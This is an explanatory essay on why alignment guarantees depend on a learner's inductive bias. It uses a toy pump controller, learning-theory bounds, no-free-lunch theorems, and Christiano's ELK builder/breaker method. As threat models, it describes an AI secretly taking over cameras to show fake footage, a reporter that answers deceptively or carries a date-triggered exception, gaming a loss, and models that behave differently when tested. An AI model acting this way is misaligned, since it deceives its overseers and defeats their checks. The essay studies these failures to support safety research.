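# Why alignment guarantees depend on a learner's inductive bias

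## What learning theory says about a trained model, and what it leaves open

Machine learning produces a program by fitting it to examples. The examples largely determine how the program behaves on similar inputs, but they leave its behaviour on other inputs open. That behaviour depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes the learner prefer one model over another when both fit the training data equally well. This matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, because a guarantee about a trained system usually has to cover inputs that nobody tried during training. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the concern that infinitely many functions match any training set and diverge elsewhere, so a model can achieve a low training loss and still act unsafely in a different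 setting.

### A pump with nineteen settings

As a toy example, suppose a pump has nineteen settings, numbered 0 to 18. A user requests a setting, and a trained controller selects the setting at which the pump runs. A model is a function from inputs to outputs, here from requested settings to actual settings. The developers have three training examples, the requests 4, 8 and 11, and in each the correct output is the requested setting.

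The obvious model returns whatever the user asks for, f(x) = x. Call it the identity model. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, supply a rival (the arithmetic is theirs, the pump is only an illustration):

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping the remainder after division by 19.

The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so this cubic model also gives the right answer on every training input. On a request for 0, the identity model returns 0 and the pump stops, but the cubic model returns 9 and the pump keeps running.

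A loss function scores an output, and the simplest one gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The sample loss is the average loss over the n training examples. Training inputs are drawn from a probability distribution P, called the training distribution. The expected loss is the average loss over all the inputs P could generate, weighted by their probability. Developers can compute the sample loss but can only estimate the expected loss, because they never see P itself.

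The hypothesis class, written H, contains every model a learner could in principle output. In the pump example, H is the set of all polynomials of degree three or less in this remainder arithmetic. Each polynomial has four coefficients with nineteen possible values each, so H contains 130,321 models. The low-loss set contains the members of H whose expected training loss is at most some small value chosen in advance.

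### The bound for a finite class

In the standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) use two steps to bound how far the sample loss can be from the expected loss for a finite class.

Fix one model before looking at any data. If the examples come independently from P and each loss lies between 0 and 1, the sample loss is an average of n independent draws whose mean is the expected loss. Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result about averages, caps the probability that the two differ by more than ε at 2·exp(−2nε²). But training picks its model after seeing the data, and it may well pick one that the sample happens to flatter. So the second step covers all the models at once, by adding up their failure probabilities, which gives at most 2|H|·exp(−2nε²), where |H| is the number of models in the class. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability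 δ and solving for ε yields the bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

|expected loss − sample loss| ≤ √( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2n ).

Suppose P spreads requests evenly over all nineteen settings and the developers log 1,000 of them. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 15.5 and the gap is at most 0.088. A controller with no errors in the log therefore has an expected error rate of at most 8.8%, at 95% confidence. Logging four times as many requests halves the bound to 0.044. Shrinking the class helps much less, because its size enters only through a logarithm. If H held only the 361 straight lines, the bound at 1,000 requests would still be 0.069. With the original three requests, the bound is 1.6, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

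The rate improves under realizability, the assumption that the true function is in H. A model with zero sample loss then has an expected loss of at most ln(|H|/δ)/n. Getting the pump's error rate under one in a thousand takes about 14,800 requests with this assumption and about 7.7 million without it.

Under this P, the cubic model is no threat, because it gives the wrong setting on sixteen of the nineteen requests and a log of reasonable length would include some of those sixteen. But suppose that while the developers were collecting data, nobody switched the pump off or used any settings other than 4, 8 and 11. P then generates only those three requests. Both models have zero sample loss and zero expected loss, and a million further requests from the same source would not separate them. The bound holds for both models without any slack, but it doesn't cover the request for 0, because it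 applies only to fresh inputs from P.

### Deployment, and what "safe" means

A deployed model's inputs come from the deployment distribution, Q, which the derivation above does not require to resemble P. An input is off-distribution if P gives it little or no probability. Suppose 1% of the pump users' requests are for 0 and the rest are for the three familiar settings. The identity model's expected loss under Q is still zero, while the cubic model's is 1%.

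Whether 1% is tolerable depends on the harm. "Aligned" has many meanings in the literature, several of them about a system's goals or intentions. The meaning here is narrow because a statistical guarantee needs something countable. Someone specifies which outputs are harmful on which inputs and states a rate. A model is safe, or aligned, if the probability that an input from Q leads to a harmful output stays below that rate. The identity model is safe at a rate of either one in a thousand or one in fifty, while the cubic model is safe only at one in fifty.

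Harm and loss are different quantities, even on P. Running at 5 when the user asked for 4 is an error, but it may harm nobody. If every harmful output also counts as an error, the rate of harm is at most the expected loss, so an upper bound on the loss also bounds the rate of harm. But if the loss doesn't penalize some harmful outputs, it can be zero however much harm those outputs do.

### Hard and soft bias

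Something has to favour the identity model over the cubic one, and it can't be the fit to the data, which is perfect in both cases. (The no-free-lunch theorems turn this observation into a general result.)

One way is to exclude the cubic model from the class. If H contains only straight lines, the identity model is the only member that fits the three examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use "inductive bias" for this kind of restriction. It is a hard bias, because models outside the class are unavailable whatever the data are. But the size of a class does not show whether it is the right one. Ebtekar and colleagues construct a second class of 361 models, made up of all the cubics that begin x³ − 4x². It contains the cubic model and excludes the identity model, yet the finite-class bound is the same for both classes. The second class looks contrived, but that is a human judgement that the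 formula does not include.

A soft bias keeps every model available and makes some of them less likely. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates it with a high-order polynomial and a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The fit uses a cubic term only when the data need one. He also gives the matching version of the bound. Before training, assign each model h a weight π(h), with the weights summing to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, each model's expected loss is at most

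sample loss + √( (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The bound no longer depends on the size of the class. In the pump example, if the 361 straight lines share half of the total weight and the remaining 129,960 polynomials share the other half, then at 1,000 requests the margin is 0.069 for the identity model and 0.088 for the cubic model. These match the earlier margins for the small and large classes respectively, so the preference gives the straight lines the tighter margin without ruling out any cubics. The weights need not describe how the learner really works because, as Wilson points out, a poor choice only loosens the bound.

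This change makes a great difference for neural networks. A network is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A computer that stores each of d parameters in 64 bits can represent at most 2^(64d) models, so the finite-class bound applies in principle. But for a network of 40 million parameters, small by current standards, bringing the gap down to 0.1 would take about 89 billion independent examples. Wilson's alternative gives more weight to models that compress well. Researchers train the network, compress it, and use the size of the compressed file in place of ln|H|. They have obtained informative bounds this way for models with billions of parameters, though these bounds, too, cover only new inputs from P.

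### Where a neural network's bias comes from

Nobody writes down π for a neural network. Its inductive bias is a by-product of decisions that engineers make mostly for other reasons, such as speed or stability.

Architecture, the arrangement of the network's computations, is the most visible of them, and it can act as a hard bias. A convolutional network applies the same small filter all over an image, which is meant to rule out models that recognize a cat on the left and miss it on the right. More often the effect is soft. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on small transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The team changed only the activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to its intermediate values. They described the replacement curves with 128 numbers, tuned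 them on one kind of text, froze them, and trained new models from scratch on another kind. Across more than 6,000 models, curves tuned on English prose mostly helped on other prose and on code, while curves tuned on mathematics questions did worse than the standard ones on both prose and code. So 128 numbers among tens of millions are enough to shift what a network learns easily. The team measured this on held-out text from the same source as the training text, so the results don't establish the effect on off-distribution inputs.

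Training begins from random weights, and their scale can matter a good deal under some conditions. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier from starting weights of different sizes, using a low learning rate and plain stochastic gradient descent (which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples). Every version got more than 99.5% of the training images right, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights down to 58.6% for the largest. Like the identity model and the cubic model, these networks agreed on nearly all the training data but differed on new inputs, even though the new images came from the same distribution. Extending the training to 5,000 passes through the data left the spread essentially unchanged.

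Other parts of the training procedure can reduce or eliminate this effect. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, Das and colleagues found a spread of only 4.3 percentage points. Regularization, which is any added pressure against certain solutions, also reduced the spread, to 0.3 points when they combined a larger learning rate with a penalty on large weights. With a well-tuned standard recipe, the spread disappeared and accuracy on new images was 94.2%. The bias of a trained network therefore depends on the rest of training as well as on its architecture and starting point.

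The choice of optimizer also affects more than accuracy. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three digit-recognition tasks in sequence. From the same starting point, Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how parameters interact, produced internal representations with fewer effective dimensions than AdamW, a close relative of Adam. The network trained with Shampoo also lost less performance on the earlier tasks. This is a position paper, and its demonstrations are tiny. There is a large separate literature on which models gradient descent in particular tends to reach.

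The order of the examples also affects the trained model. Each update starts from the weights the previous one left, so training on batch A and then batch B gives a different result from training on B and then A. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports a large effect in arithmetic modulo 9973. Two orderings that stayed fixed from one pass to the next led to 99.5% accuracy on new problems, while reshuffling the same examples on every pass led to 0.30% after 5,000 passes. This is a single-author preprint about one artificial task, so it is weak evidence about language models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports smaller effects. Putting text with more varied verbs first raised accuracy on one test of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average across models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, but gave no benefit at the largest size.

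Most deployed systems go through pretraining, a long first phase of training on general data, before developers fine-tune them on something narrower. Pretraining is a source of bias for fine-tuning, and probably a very large one. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that pretrained networks can have an entirely different set of biases from networks that start from random weights. The pretraining data need not resemble the later task. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) examines whether training first on structured sequences that contain no language gives models better starting weights for learning language. A pump controller that had already learned a hundred other dials, all of which did what the user asked, would presumably learn the identity model from three examples.

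What a network learns in pretraining presumably does not carry over to fine-tuning automatically. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyzes a very simple kind of network mathematically and finds that the carry-over depends on the initialization. For some initial scales, fine-tuning reuses what pretraining learned with minimal change. For others, it learns new features independently of the pretraining. In another regime, it neither learns new features nor draws on the old ones.

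## Three ways to write an alignment guarantee

The same training examples can produce different models if an engineer changes the optimizer, the starting weights or the pretraining data. So anyone who guarantees that a system is safe has to specify which models the guarantee covers. It might cover all the models that fit the data, nearly all the models that a particular training method produces, or one finished network. The first step in judging an alignment guarantee is to find its quantifier, the word such as "every" or "some" that sets which models it covers.

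### The three forms in symbols

L(h) is the expected training loss of a model h, and λ is the small value that defines the low-loss set. R(h) is the probability that h produces a harmful output on an input drawn from the deployment distribution Q, and τ is the highest rate of harm that people have agreed to tolerate. A model is safe if R(h) ≤ τ.

An every-model guarantee covers each member of the low-loss set, whichever one training returns:

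for every h in H, if L(h) ≤ λ then R(h) ≤ τ.

A procedure guarantee covers a way of training, A. The procedure takes a sample S of examples and the random choices r of one run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and returns a model A(S, r). The guarantee is that this model is safe with high probability:

Pr[ R(A(S, r)) ≤ τ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over S and r, and δ is the share of runs that may go wrong.

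A single-network guarantee covers one network, g, whose weights are on a disk for anyone with access to examine:

R(g) ≤ τ.

For the pump controller, one of these guarantees can hold while another fails. If the training distribution contains only requests for 4, 8 and 11, nineteen of the 130,321 polynomials have zero expected loss, namely x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) with c from 0 to 18. Each gives a different setting on a request for 0, and only the identity model (c = 0) stops the pump. Suppose that failing to stop is the harm, that 1% of real requests are for 0, and that the tolerated rate of harm is one in a thousand. The every-model guarantee is then false, because eighteen of the nineteen models are unsafe. But a procedure that always returns the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data satisfies the procedure guarantee with δ = 0, while one that picks among the nineteen at random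 returns a safe model about 5% of the time. Anyone with a finished controller can check the single-network guarantee by reading off c.

R is an average over Q, which is the wrong measure if someone is choosing inputs to cause harm. AISI points out that arguments from average behaviour give little assurance when an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states. To protect against an attacker, all three forms of the guarantee must also hold for every input.

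### What could support each form

Establishing an every-model guarantee requires a proof, or an exhaustive check when the class is as small as the pump's. A single unsafe low-loss network found in an experiment refutes the guarantee, but no number of safe ones confirms it, because the networks that training returns may come from only a small part of the low-loss set.

The evidence for a procedure guarantee is either a theory of which models the procedure produces or a record of repeated runs. If a hundred independent runs all return safe models, that shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of runs go wrong. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Nobody can afford to train a large language model that many times, so researchers repeat runs on small models and assume that large ones behave the same way.

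A guarantee about a single network can use evidence from examining its weights and from testing it on inputs from Q, if anyone can obtain them. It doesn't require knowing how the network was produced.

An every-model guarantee implies the other two if training reached the low-loss set. The finite-class bound or a test on fresh inputs from P can establish this with a stated confidence. The reverse implications fail. For example, the lowest-degree procedure is safe for the pump even though most low-loss controllers are unsafe. A procedure guarantee also does not show that a particular network is safe, because if one run in a hundred goes wrong, the network may have come from that run. A certificate for one network does not apply to the network produced by another run with different starting weights.

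Developers can still build a procedure guarantee from single-network checks by training a network, examining it and releasing it only if it passes. If the check wrongly passes an unsafe network in at most one run in a hundred, the procedure releases an unsafe network no more often than that, though it may often release nothing.

Every-model statements do appear in the alignment literature, but they need careful reading. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Evan Hubinger calls an objective function "outer aligned" if all models that perform optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, are aligned in their intentions. In a footnote, he explains that these conditions mean optimal loss on every data point the model ever encounters, so no off-distribution inputs remain. The definition therefore describes an objective and guarantees nothing about a network trained on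 a finite sample. Hubinger uses a separate term, robustness, for performing well off-distribution. A reviewer of the post found that term unclear, arguing that no agent can perform too well off-distribution unless something still constrains the distribution.

### Why anyone wants the every-model form

An every-model guarantee requires no knowledge of inductive bias. It would still hold with a new optimizer or a thousandfold increase in model size, provided that H included the new models and training still reached a low loss. A procedure guarantee might need new evidence after each change.

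Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which now works on estimating how individual trained networks behave. In *My research methodology* (2021), he argues for aiming at a guarantee roughly this strong. He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He writes that most techniques for avoiding this depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalize and how both change with scale. He looks for algorithms that would work however those facts turn out. An algorithm fails his test if anyone can tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. It also has to be competitive, meaning roughly that it takes only slightly more resources than ordinary training without the safeguards.

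The work alternates between proposing an algorithm and trying to break it. In one proposal, an AI predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. In Christiano's failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do. Its search for highly rated plans then finds one that secretly takes control of the cameras and makes them show fake footage that looks better than any real outcome. He thinks this is pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. He still rejects the proposal, because the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world.

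Christiano's reasoning is partly practical. Inventing one failure story is often easier than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice, and the story can use a toy case too simple to be worth an experiment. An algorithm that survives many such stories also has a good chance of working on future systems that nobody can yet describe. The rest of his reasoning is an intuition that egregious misalignment should be avoidable. One commenter objected that it is the default result of optimizing for almost anything, and that nobody can yet write code that avoids it. Christiano compared it to a malicious zip file that makes a computer log its owner's keystrokes. Carelessly written software may well allow this, but competent programmers should be able to prevent it whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. He accepts that egregious misalignment is in some sense the default, but regards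 it as an avoidable design mistake.

He puts the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and he attributes his optimism largely to "a soup of optimistic intuitions". If he fails, he expects to learn which simple cases make misalignment look inevitable. If he succeeds, he expects to have convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story, but no literal proof of safety, and experiments might still turn up a problem. Confidence in most ciphers rests on a similar record of failed attacks, but such a record isn't a guarantee in any of the three forms above.

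### The builder and the breaker

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turn this method into a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker tries to describe a situation where it fails. Their running example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what the camera will show. They want to add a "reporter" to the network that answers questions using the information represented in the predictor, including whether somebody has tampered with the camera.

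The builder first proposes training the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence, hoping it will also answer harder ones honestly. The breaker responds with a test case, a description of how the predictor might work internally. In the opening round, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities. The builder then describes the reporter that training should produce in this case, and the breaker describes a bad one that training could produce instead, such as a reporter that answers as a human watching the video would. The honest reporter and the imitator give the same answers to the training questions, so their losses are identical.

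The builder may now argue that the scenario is implausible by asking for more detail until a contradiction appears. Christiano had to drop one of his own scenarios this way. He had imagined an AI that models the world atom by atom, then noticed that it would have to simulate the computer it runs on. He soon found a less extreme version that avoided this contradiction but left him with the original problem. The breaker needs a new test case if the objection succeeds, and the builder needs a new strategy if it fails.

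The breaker can claim a failure only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. Replacing the diamond with a fake and taking the original counts as theft, but swapping its atoms one by one over many years is too borderline to count.

In three further rounds, the builder collects better training data. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels what really happened. The breaker wins all three rounds. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the builder must add a regularizer or some other inductive bias, but none of the regularizers they then try works in the worst case either.

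### Which models the worst-case standard covers

Some passages in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (the ELK report) read like a demand for an every-model guarantee. Christiano and colleagues write that the strategy must not fail if the predictor uses a Bayes net, "regardless of how likely that is". They want a method that works no matter how training shapes the model internally. They worry if two reporters have the same loss, even without knowing which one gradient descent would find.

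But in a footnote, Christiano and colleagues decline to consider one kind of low-loss model because they think realistic regularization would remove it. For example, a reporter could answer every question correctly unless the year is 2022, and in that case answer "banana". If all the training data predate 2022, this model has a perfect loss, so under an every-model standard it would defeat every strategy in the report. In another footnote, they describe the counterexamples they do accept as weird ones that "seem plausible but unlikely".

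Their standard is therefore better written as a procedure guarantee that has to hold under every plausible account of how networks learn. Call the set of such accounts W, and write Pr_w for probabilities if account w is true:

for every w in W, Pr_w[ R(A(S, r)) ≤ τ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

If W contains only the true account, the requirement is an ordinary procedure guarantee. If W instead includes, for each low-loss model, an account on which training returns that model, the requirement becomes an every-model guarantee. Christiano's position lies between these extremes, and exactly where depends on how "plausible" is interpreted.

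Christiano deliberately leaves that open. A commenter on *My research methodology* asked how his standard differs from a stricter one that admits any failure that is logically and physically possible. He replied that plausibility is a spectrum and that nobody needs to draw a firm line, as long as the most plausible remaining failure keeps getting less plausible. That is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it is not enough for someone who has to rely on the result, because two people who disagree about whether the banana model belongs in W will also disagree about whether the guarantee holds.

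The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), asks when worst-case assumptions make sense. A misaligned AI that is already running may search for any gap in its overseers' checks, so closing only some of the gaps achieves little. But gradient descent doesn't select for the most dangerous model, so if a few misaligned models could get through training, the risk depends on how common they are. Shlegeris argues that if half the models training might find were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be a half. Hubinger and colleagues make the same kind of claim when they argue that most of these models would be misaligned. These proportions have to be measured by how often training produces each kind of model, which may not match how many of each kind exist.

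If he is right, an every-model guarantee is stronger than safety requires. But he also describes a reason to seek it anyway. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works under this assumption also works under milder ones. If no method works, they learn that they must keep eavesdroppers out some other way. Christiano's argument is largely of this type, so it doesn't depend on believing that training will return the worst available model. But it loses its force if somebody shows that the pessimistic assumption makes the problem impossible to solve.

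### Steering the bias instead

Like Christiano, AISI starts from the fact that many functions fit the training data and diverge elsewhere, but it draws a different practical conclusion. Frontier models are hard to interpret in deployment, so AISI considers understanding and steering inductive bias the most practical way to prevent bad generalization. Researchers would steer the bias through the design choices that produce it, from the optimizer to the way the system splits text into units. AISI wants to steer learning while it happens, whereas current practice is mostly to evaluate the finished model. If researchers could tell from a learning-rate schedule that a run was heading for harmful behaviour, they could stop it before spending the money.

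This is a programme for obtaining procedure guarantees, but the theory it needs does not exist yet. AISI acknowledges that most current explanations of off-distribution failures are made after the fact and could not have predicted them. It lists as open questions how much generalization depends on random initialization, and which optimizers and architectures favour helpful over deceptive behaviour. The value of δ will be unknown until these questions are answered.

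The disagreement with Christiano is narrower than it appears, because he and his colleagues concede that any hope of good generalization requires either regularization or some hypothesis about what gradient descent tends to learn. They prefer to write the bias into the training objective, where they can reason about it on paper, while AISI also wants to measure the biases that training already has. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano reports that many optimists he has met in machine learning expect to find a way to get sufficiently capable models to generalize as intended. He has traditionally avoided relying on this because he feared that the models would learn to game the loss function.

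The main question is therefore whether anyone can know a bias well enough to base a guarantee on it before training a system more capable than any so far. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" raises the concern that a method could work on human-level systems and fail soon afterwards with little warning. Measurements of bias in today's models address that concern only if the biases persist as models grow, and some do not. For example, the benefit of starting training on text with more varied verbs had disappeared by the time models reached 410 million parameters.

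### What "incoherent" can mean

A critic who calls the every-model requirement incoherent might be making any of three charges, and each needs different evidence.

One objection is that the requirement is ill-formed, so it is neither true nor false. This is a fair objection to a loose version such as "safe for every model that does well in training", which doesn't specify the models, inputs or harms. But once somebody fixes H, P, Q, λ, τ and the list of harmful outputs, the formula is either true or false, and for the pump at one in a thousand it is false. The objection is stronger against "no plausible failure story". In *My research methodology*, Christiano calls his problem statement incredibly imprecise, though he believes there is a precise problem behind it.

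The critic may instead mean that the requirement is clear but no method can meet it. That takes a proof, and the proof has to state what a method is allowed to change. With the pump's class, data and tolerated rate all fixed, no optimizer can help, because the eighteen unsafe controllers stay in the low-loss set whichever model training returns. But if the developers add requests for 0 to the training distribution, only the identity model still has zero loss, and the every-model guarantee becomes true. (With λ above zero, those requests must also be common enough for a wrong answer to push the loss past λ.)

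The remaining objection is that people can meet the requirement only trivially. If the tolerated rate is raised to one in fifty, all nineteen controllers pass because requests for 0 are rare. If H contains only constant functions, no model fits the data, so the low-loss set is empty and the guarantee holds vacuously. The guarantee also holds if H contains only straight lines, but only because whoever chose that class already knew that the right controller was a straight line. If they had chosen the rival class of 361 cubics, the only model to fit the data would have kept the pump running when the user asked for 0.

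## The no-free-lunch test of a promise about every low-loss model

The every-model guarantee for the pump failed because eighteen unsafe controllers fit the three examples as well as the safe one did. The no-free-lunch theorems suggest that this problem is not limited to the pump. They prove that data alone cannot determine what a learner should expect on inputs outside the data. Critics have good objections to the best-known of these theorems, but those objections don't apply to a simpler argument against the every-model guarantee.

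### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose the hypothesis class contains every function from the pump's nineteen settings to its nineteen settings, instead of only the polynomials of degree three or less. Each function is a table with nineteen rows, one for each request, and each row can hold any of nineteen values. The examples 4, 8 and 11 fix three rows and leave sixteen free, so 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the examples perfectly.

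Fixing the row for 0 as well, at any one value, leaves fifteen rows free, so 19^15 of the fitting functions, about 15 quintillion, give that value. This count is the same for all nineteen values, so exactly one in nineteen fitting functions stops the pump on a request for 0.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove the general form. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m distinct inputs observed, k^(n−m) functions fit the observations. At any unobserved input, each possible output comes from k^(n−m−1) of these functions. Neither count depends on which outputs were observed, so three examples in which the pump does what the user asked leave the row for 0 as open as three examples of random behaviour would.

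The nineteen polynomials that fit the examples also split evenly, but one correct answer to a request for 0 eliminates all the unsafe ones. In the class of all functions, the same answer determines one row and gives the learner no information about the remaining fifteen.

A learner with no preference among the functions that fit the training data can't do better than chance on requests outside that data. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a Bayesian statistician who starts by giving every function the same probability. After the three examples, the statistician still gives each setting a probability of 1/19 when the request is for 0. They also consider someone who draws fitting functions at random and keeps the first one that passes a test on held-out requests. If the test has two requests, about one function in 361 passes, and those that pass still behave randomly on every request outside the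 training data and the test. So a developer who trains repeatedly and releases whichever model passes also needs some bias in the training, because without it a pass is informative only about the test inputs.

### Two theorems about learners

The averaged theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, applies this kind of counting to learning algorithms. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) introduces it with an example in which someone predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of previous mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Its average error is therefore 1/2, whether it predicts that good oatmeal will follow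 good oatmeal or predicts the opposite.

Wolpert's theorem extends this to classification, where a learner assigns one of two labels to each input and the labels may be partly random. If all possible learning situations have equal weight, every algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on inputs outside its training set. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. An algorithm that picks the model with the most training errors would therefore do as well on average as one that picks the model with the fewest.

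The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* contains a worst-case theorem that doesn't put weights on learning situations. Lecture slides in NTUA's *No Free Lunch* state it in full. Take any learning algorithm for two-label classification and any number of examples m smaller than half the number of possible inputs. Then some distribution of labelled inputs exists for which

- a perfect function exists, with zero expected error, and
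- with probability at least 1/7 over the choice of training sample, the algorithm returns a model with an expected error of at least 1/8.

The proof starts with 2m equally likely inputs, each labelled by a coin toss. A sample of m examples covers at most half of these inputs. On each of the others, the algorithm's answer is independent of the coin toss, so it is wrong with probability 1/2. Averaged over all labellings and samples, its error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. An average can't exceed all of its terms, so at least one labelling gives the algorithm an expected error of 1/4 or more. The rest of the proof uses that labelling.

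Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia give the final step. The algorithm's expected accuracy on this labelling is at most 3/4. If its error is at most 1/8 with probability p, its accuracy is at least 7/8 with that probability, so p × 7/8 can't exceed 3/4 and p is at most 6/7. The error therefore exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The result is very secure, since Hirata (2025) formalized it in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

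The condition on m is easy to satisfy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10^47 possible strings of ten words, so no training set will ever contain half of them. But the theorem shows that for any fixed learner there is some target on which that learner fails. In an alignment guarantee the target is already fixed, because somebody has specified which outputs are harmful, and the uncertainty is instead about which model training will return.

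### One patched model is enough

So hold the target fixed and vary the model. Let g be as good as a model can be, with zero training loss and no harmful outputs anywhere. Let U be a set of inputs to which the training distribution P gives no probability, and suppose that each input x in U has at least one possible harmful output, b(x). Build a second model:

g′(x) = b(x) if x is in U, and g′(x) = g(x) otherwise.

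The two models differ only on inputs that P never generates, so L(g′) = L(g) = 0 and g′ belongs to the low-loss set. In deployment, g′ does harm whenever an input is in U, so its rate of harm R(g′) is Q(U), the probability of U under the deployment distribution. If 2% of deployment inputs are in U, R(g′) is 2%. A guarantee about every low-loss model in a class that contains g′ is therefore false if the rate of harm it tolerates is below 2%.

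This requires only one bad model, with no averaging over functions and no assumptions about how common such models are or how training selects among them. As with the pump's unsafe controllers, g′ would remain in the low-loss set even with a better optimizer or more data from P.

One might hope that a large enough training set contains a little of everything, which would leave U empty. But the low-loss set normally allows some loss, and a patch can use up that allowance. When no output can cost more than 1, changing the model on a set of inputs B adds at most P(B) to the loss. Suppose the allowance λ is one in a thousand. Suppose also that one training input in 2,000 is an emergency request, while in deployment it is one in fifty. A model that mishandles every emergency has a training loss of at most 0.0005, well inside the limit, and again does harm on 2% of deployment inputs. (Bounds that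 keep Q close to P work by excluding mismatches of this size.)

The argument assumes that the class contains the patched model. The class of all functions does. The assumption is mild for large enough neural networks, since the universal approximation theorems show that they can approximate arbitrary functions. A network of a particular size may not satisfy it, because the network needs enough spare capacity to recognize the inputs in U and switch to a different output. The reporter in the ELK report that answers "banana" in 2022 is a patched model of this kind.

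Christiano and his colleagues expected regularization to remove the patch. They may well be right, since there is little reason to expect gradient descent to produce a model with such an arbitrary exception. But this is a belief about inductive bias, and an every-model guarantee is meant to hold without such beliefs. Anyone who excludes patched models for this reason has moved to a procedure guarantee and needs evidence about the procedure.

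It is fair to test a general guarantee against a strange case. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that worst-case analysis is appropriate when people ask for a general guarantee, because such a guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult conditions. Someone who finds this standard too strict can ask for a weaker guarantee.

### Real targets are not random

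The usual objection to no-free-lunch theorems is that the problems people want to solve are nothing like a random table. In a position paper that Ebtekar and colleagues discuss, Micah Goldblum and colleagues argue that real datasets and machine-learning models share a low-complexity structure, and that this lets a single kind of model generalize across many domains.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert's averaged theorem gives every learning situation the same weight, which amounts to assuming that examples never carry information about new cases. Under that assumption learning is impossible, so all algorithms do equally badly. Wolpert had replied that uneven weights could favour one algorithm as easily as another, and supported this with averages over all the possible ways of assigning the weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he would then also have to justify treating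 all those assignments equally. They put the burden of proof on him, and I think most readers would agree that he hasn't met it.

They keep a weaker claim, close to the textbook theorem, that any algorithm working from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

They also explain how ordinary learning methods can be justified despite this. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a chosen hypothesis class. Empirical risk minimization, for example, picks the model in the class with the fewest training errors. For a finite class F and n training examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best model in F by at most √(ln|F| / 2n). With the 361 straight lines and 1,000 examples, that is about 5.4 percentage points. The perverse method that picks the model with the most training errors has an expected error within the same margin of the worst model's.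 Empirical risk minimization is therefore better than the perverse method relative to any class small enough for the bound to be informative.

This is a good answer to the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but it doesn't rule out the patched model. Suppose that only simple targets occur in nature and that everyone knows the pump's target is the identity function. The cubic model still belongs to the class of polynomials and has zero loss on requests for 4, 8 and 11. Whether the cubic could be the true function in nature doesn't determine whether training could return it.

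The justification relative to a class doesn't separate the two models either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald define empirical risk minimization with an arbitrary rule for breaking ties, and the identity model and the cubic model tie, so the method can choose either one.

### Whether testing would expose the patch

Developers can also use tests that aren't drawn from P, such as writing unusual prompts, hiring people to attack the system, or simulating emergencies. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what such tests can establish if they measure only behaviour. The paper calls two models normatively indistinguishable if they differ in alignment but produce the same distribution of test results.

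His theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes a finite set of interactions.
- The models under consideration include some whose behaviour can depend on a signal correlated with being tested.
- Two of these models behave identically in the observed interactions and differently elsewhere.

No test restricted to those interactions can therefore distinguish the two models. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's prompts and the model's responses. These probabilities are the same for both models, so any score computed from the transcripts has the same distribution too.

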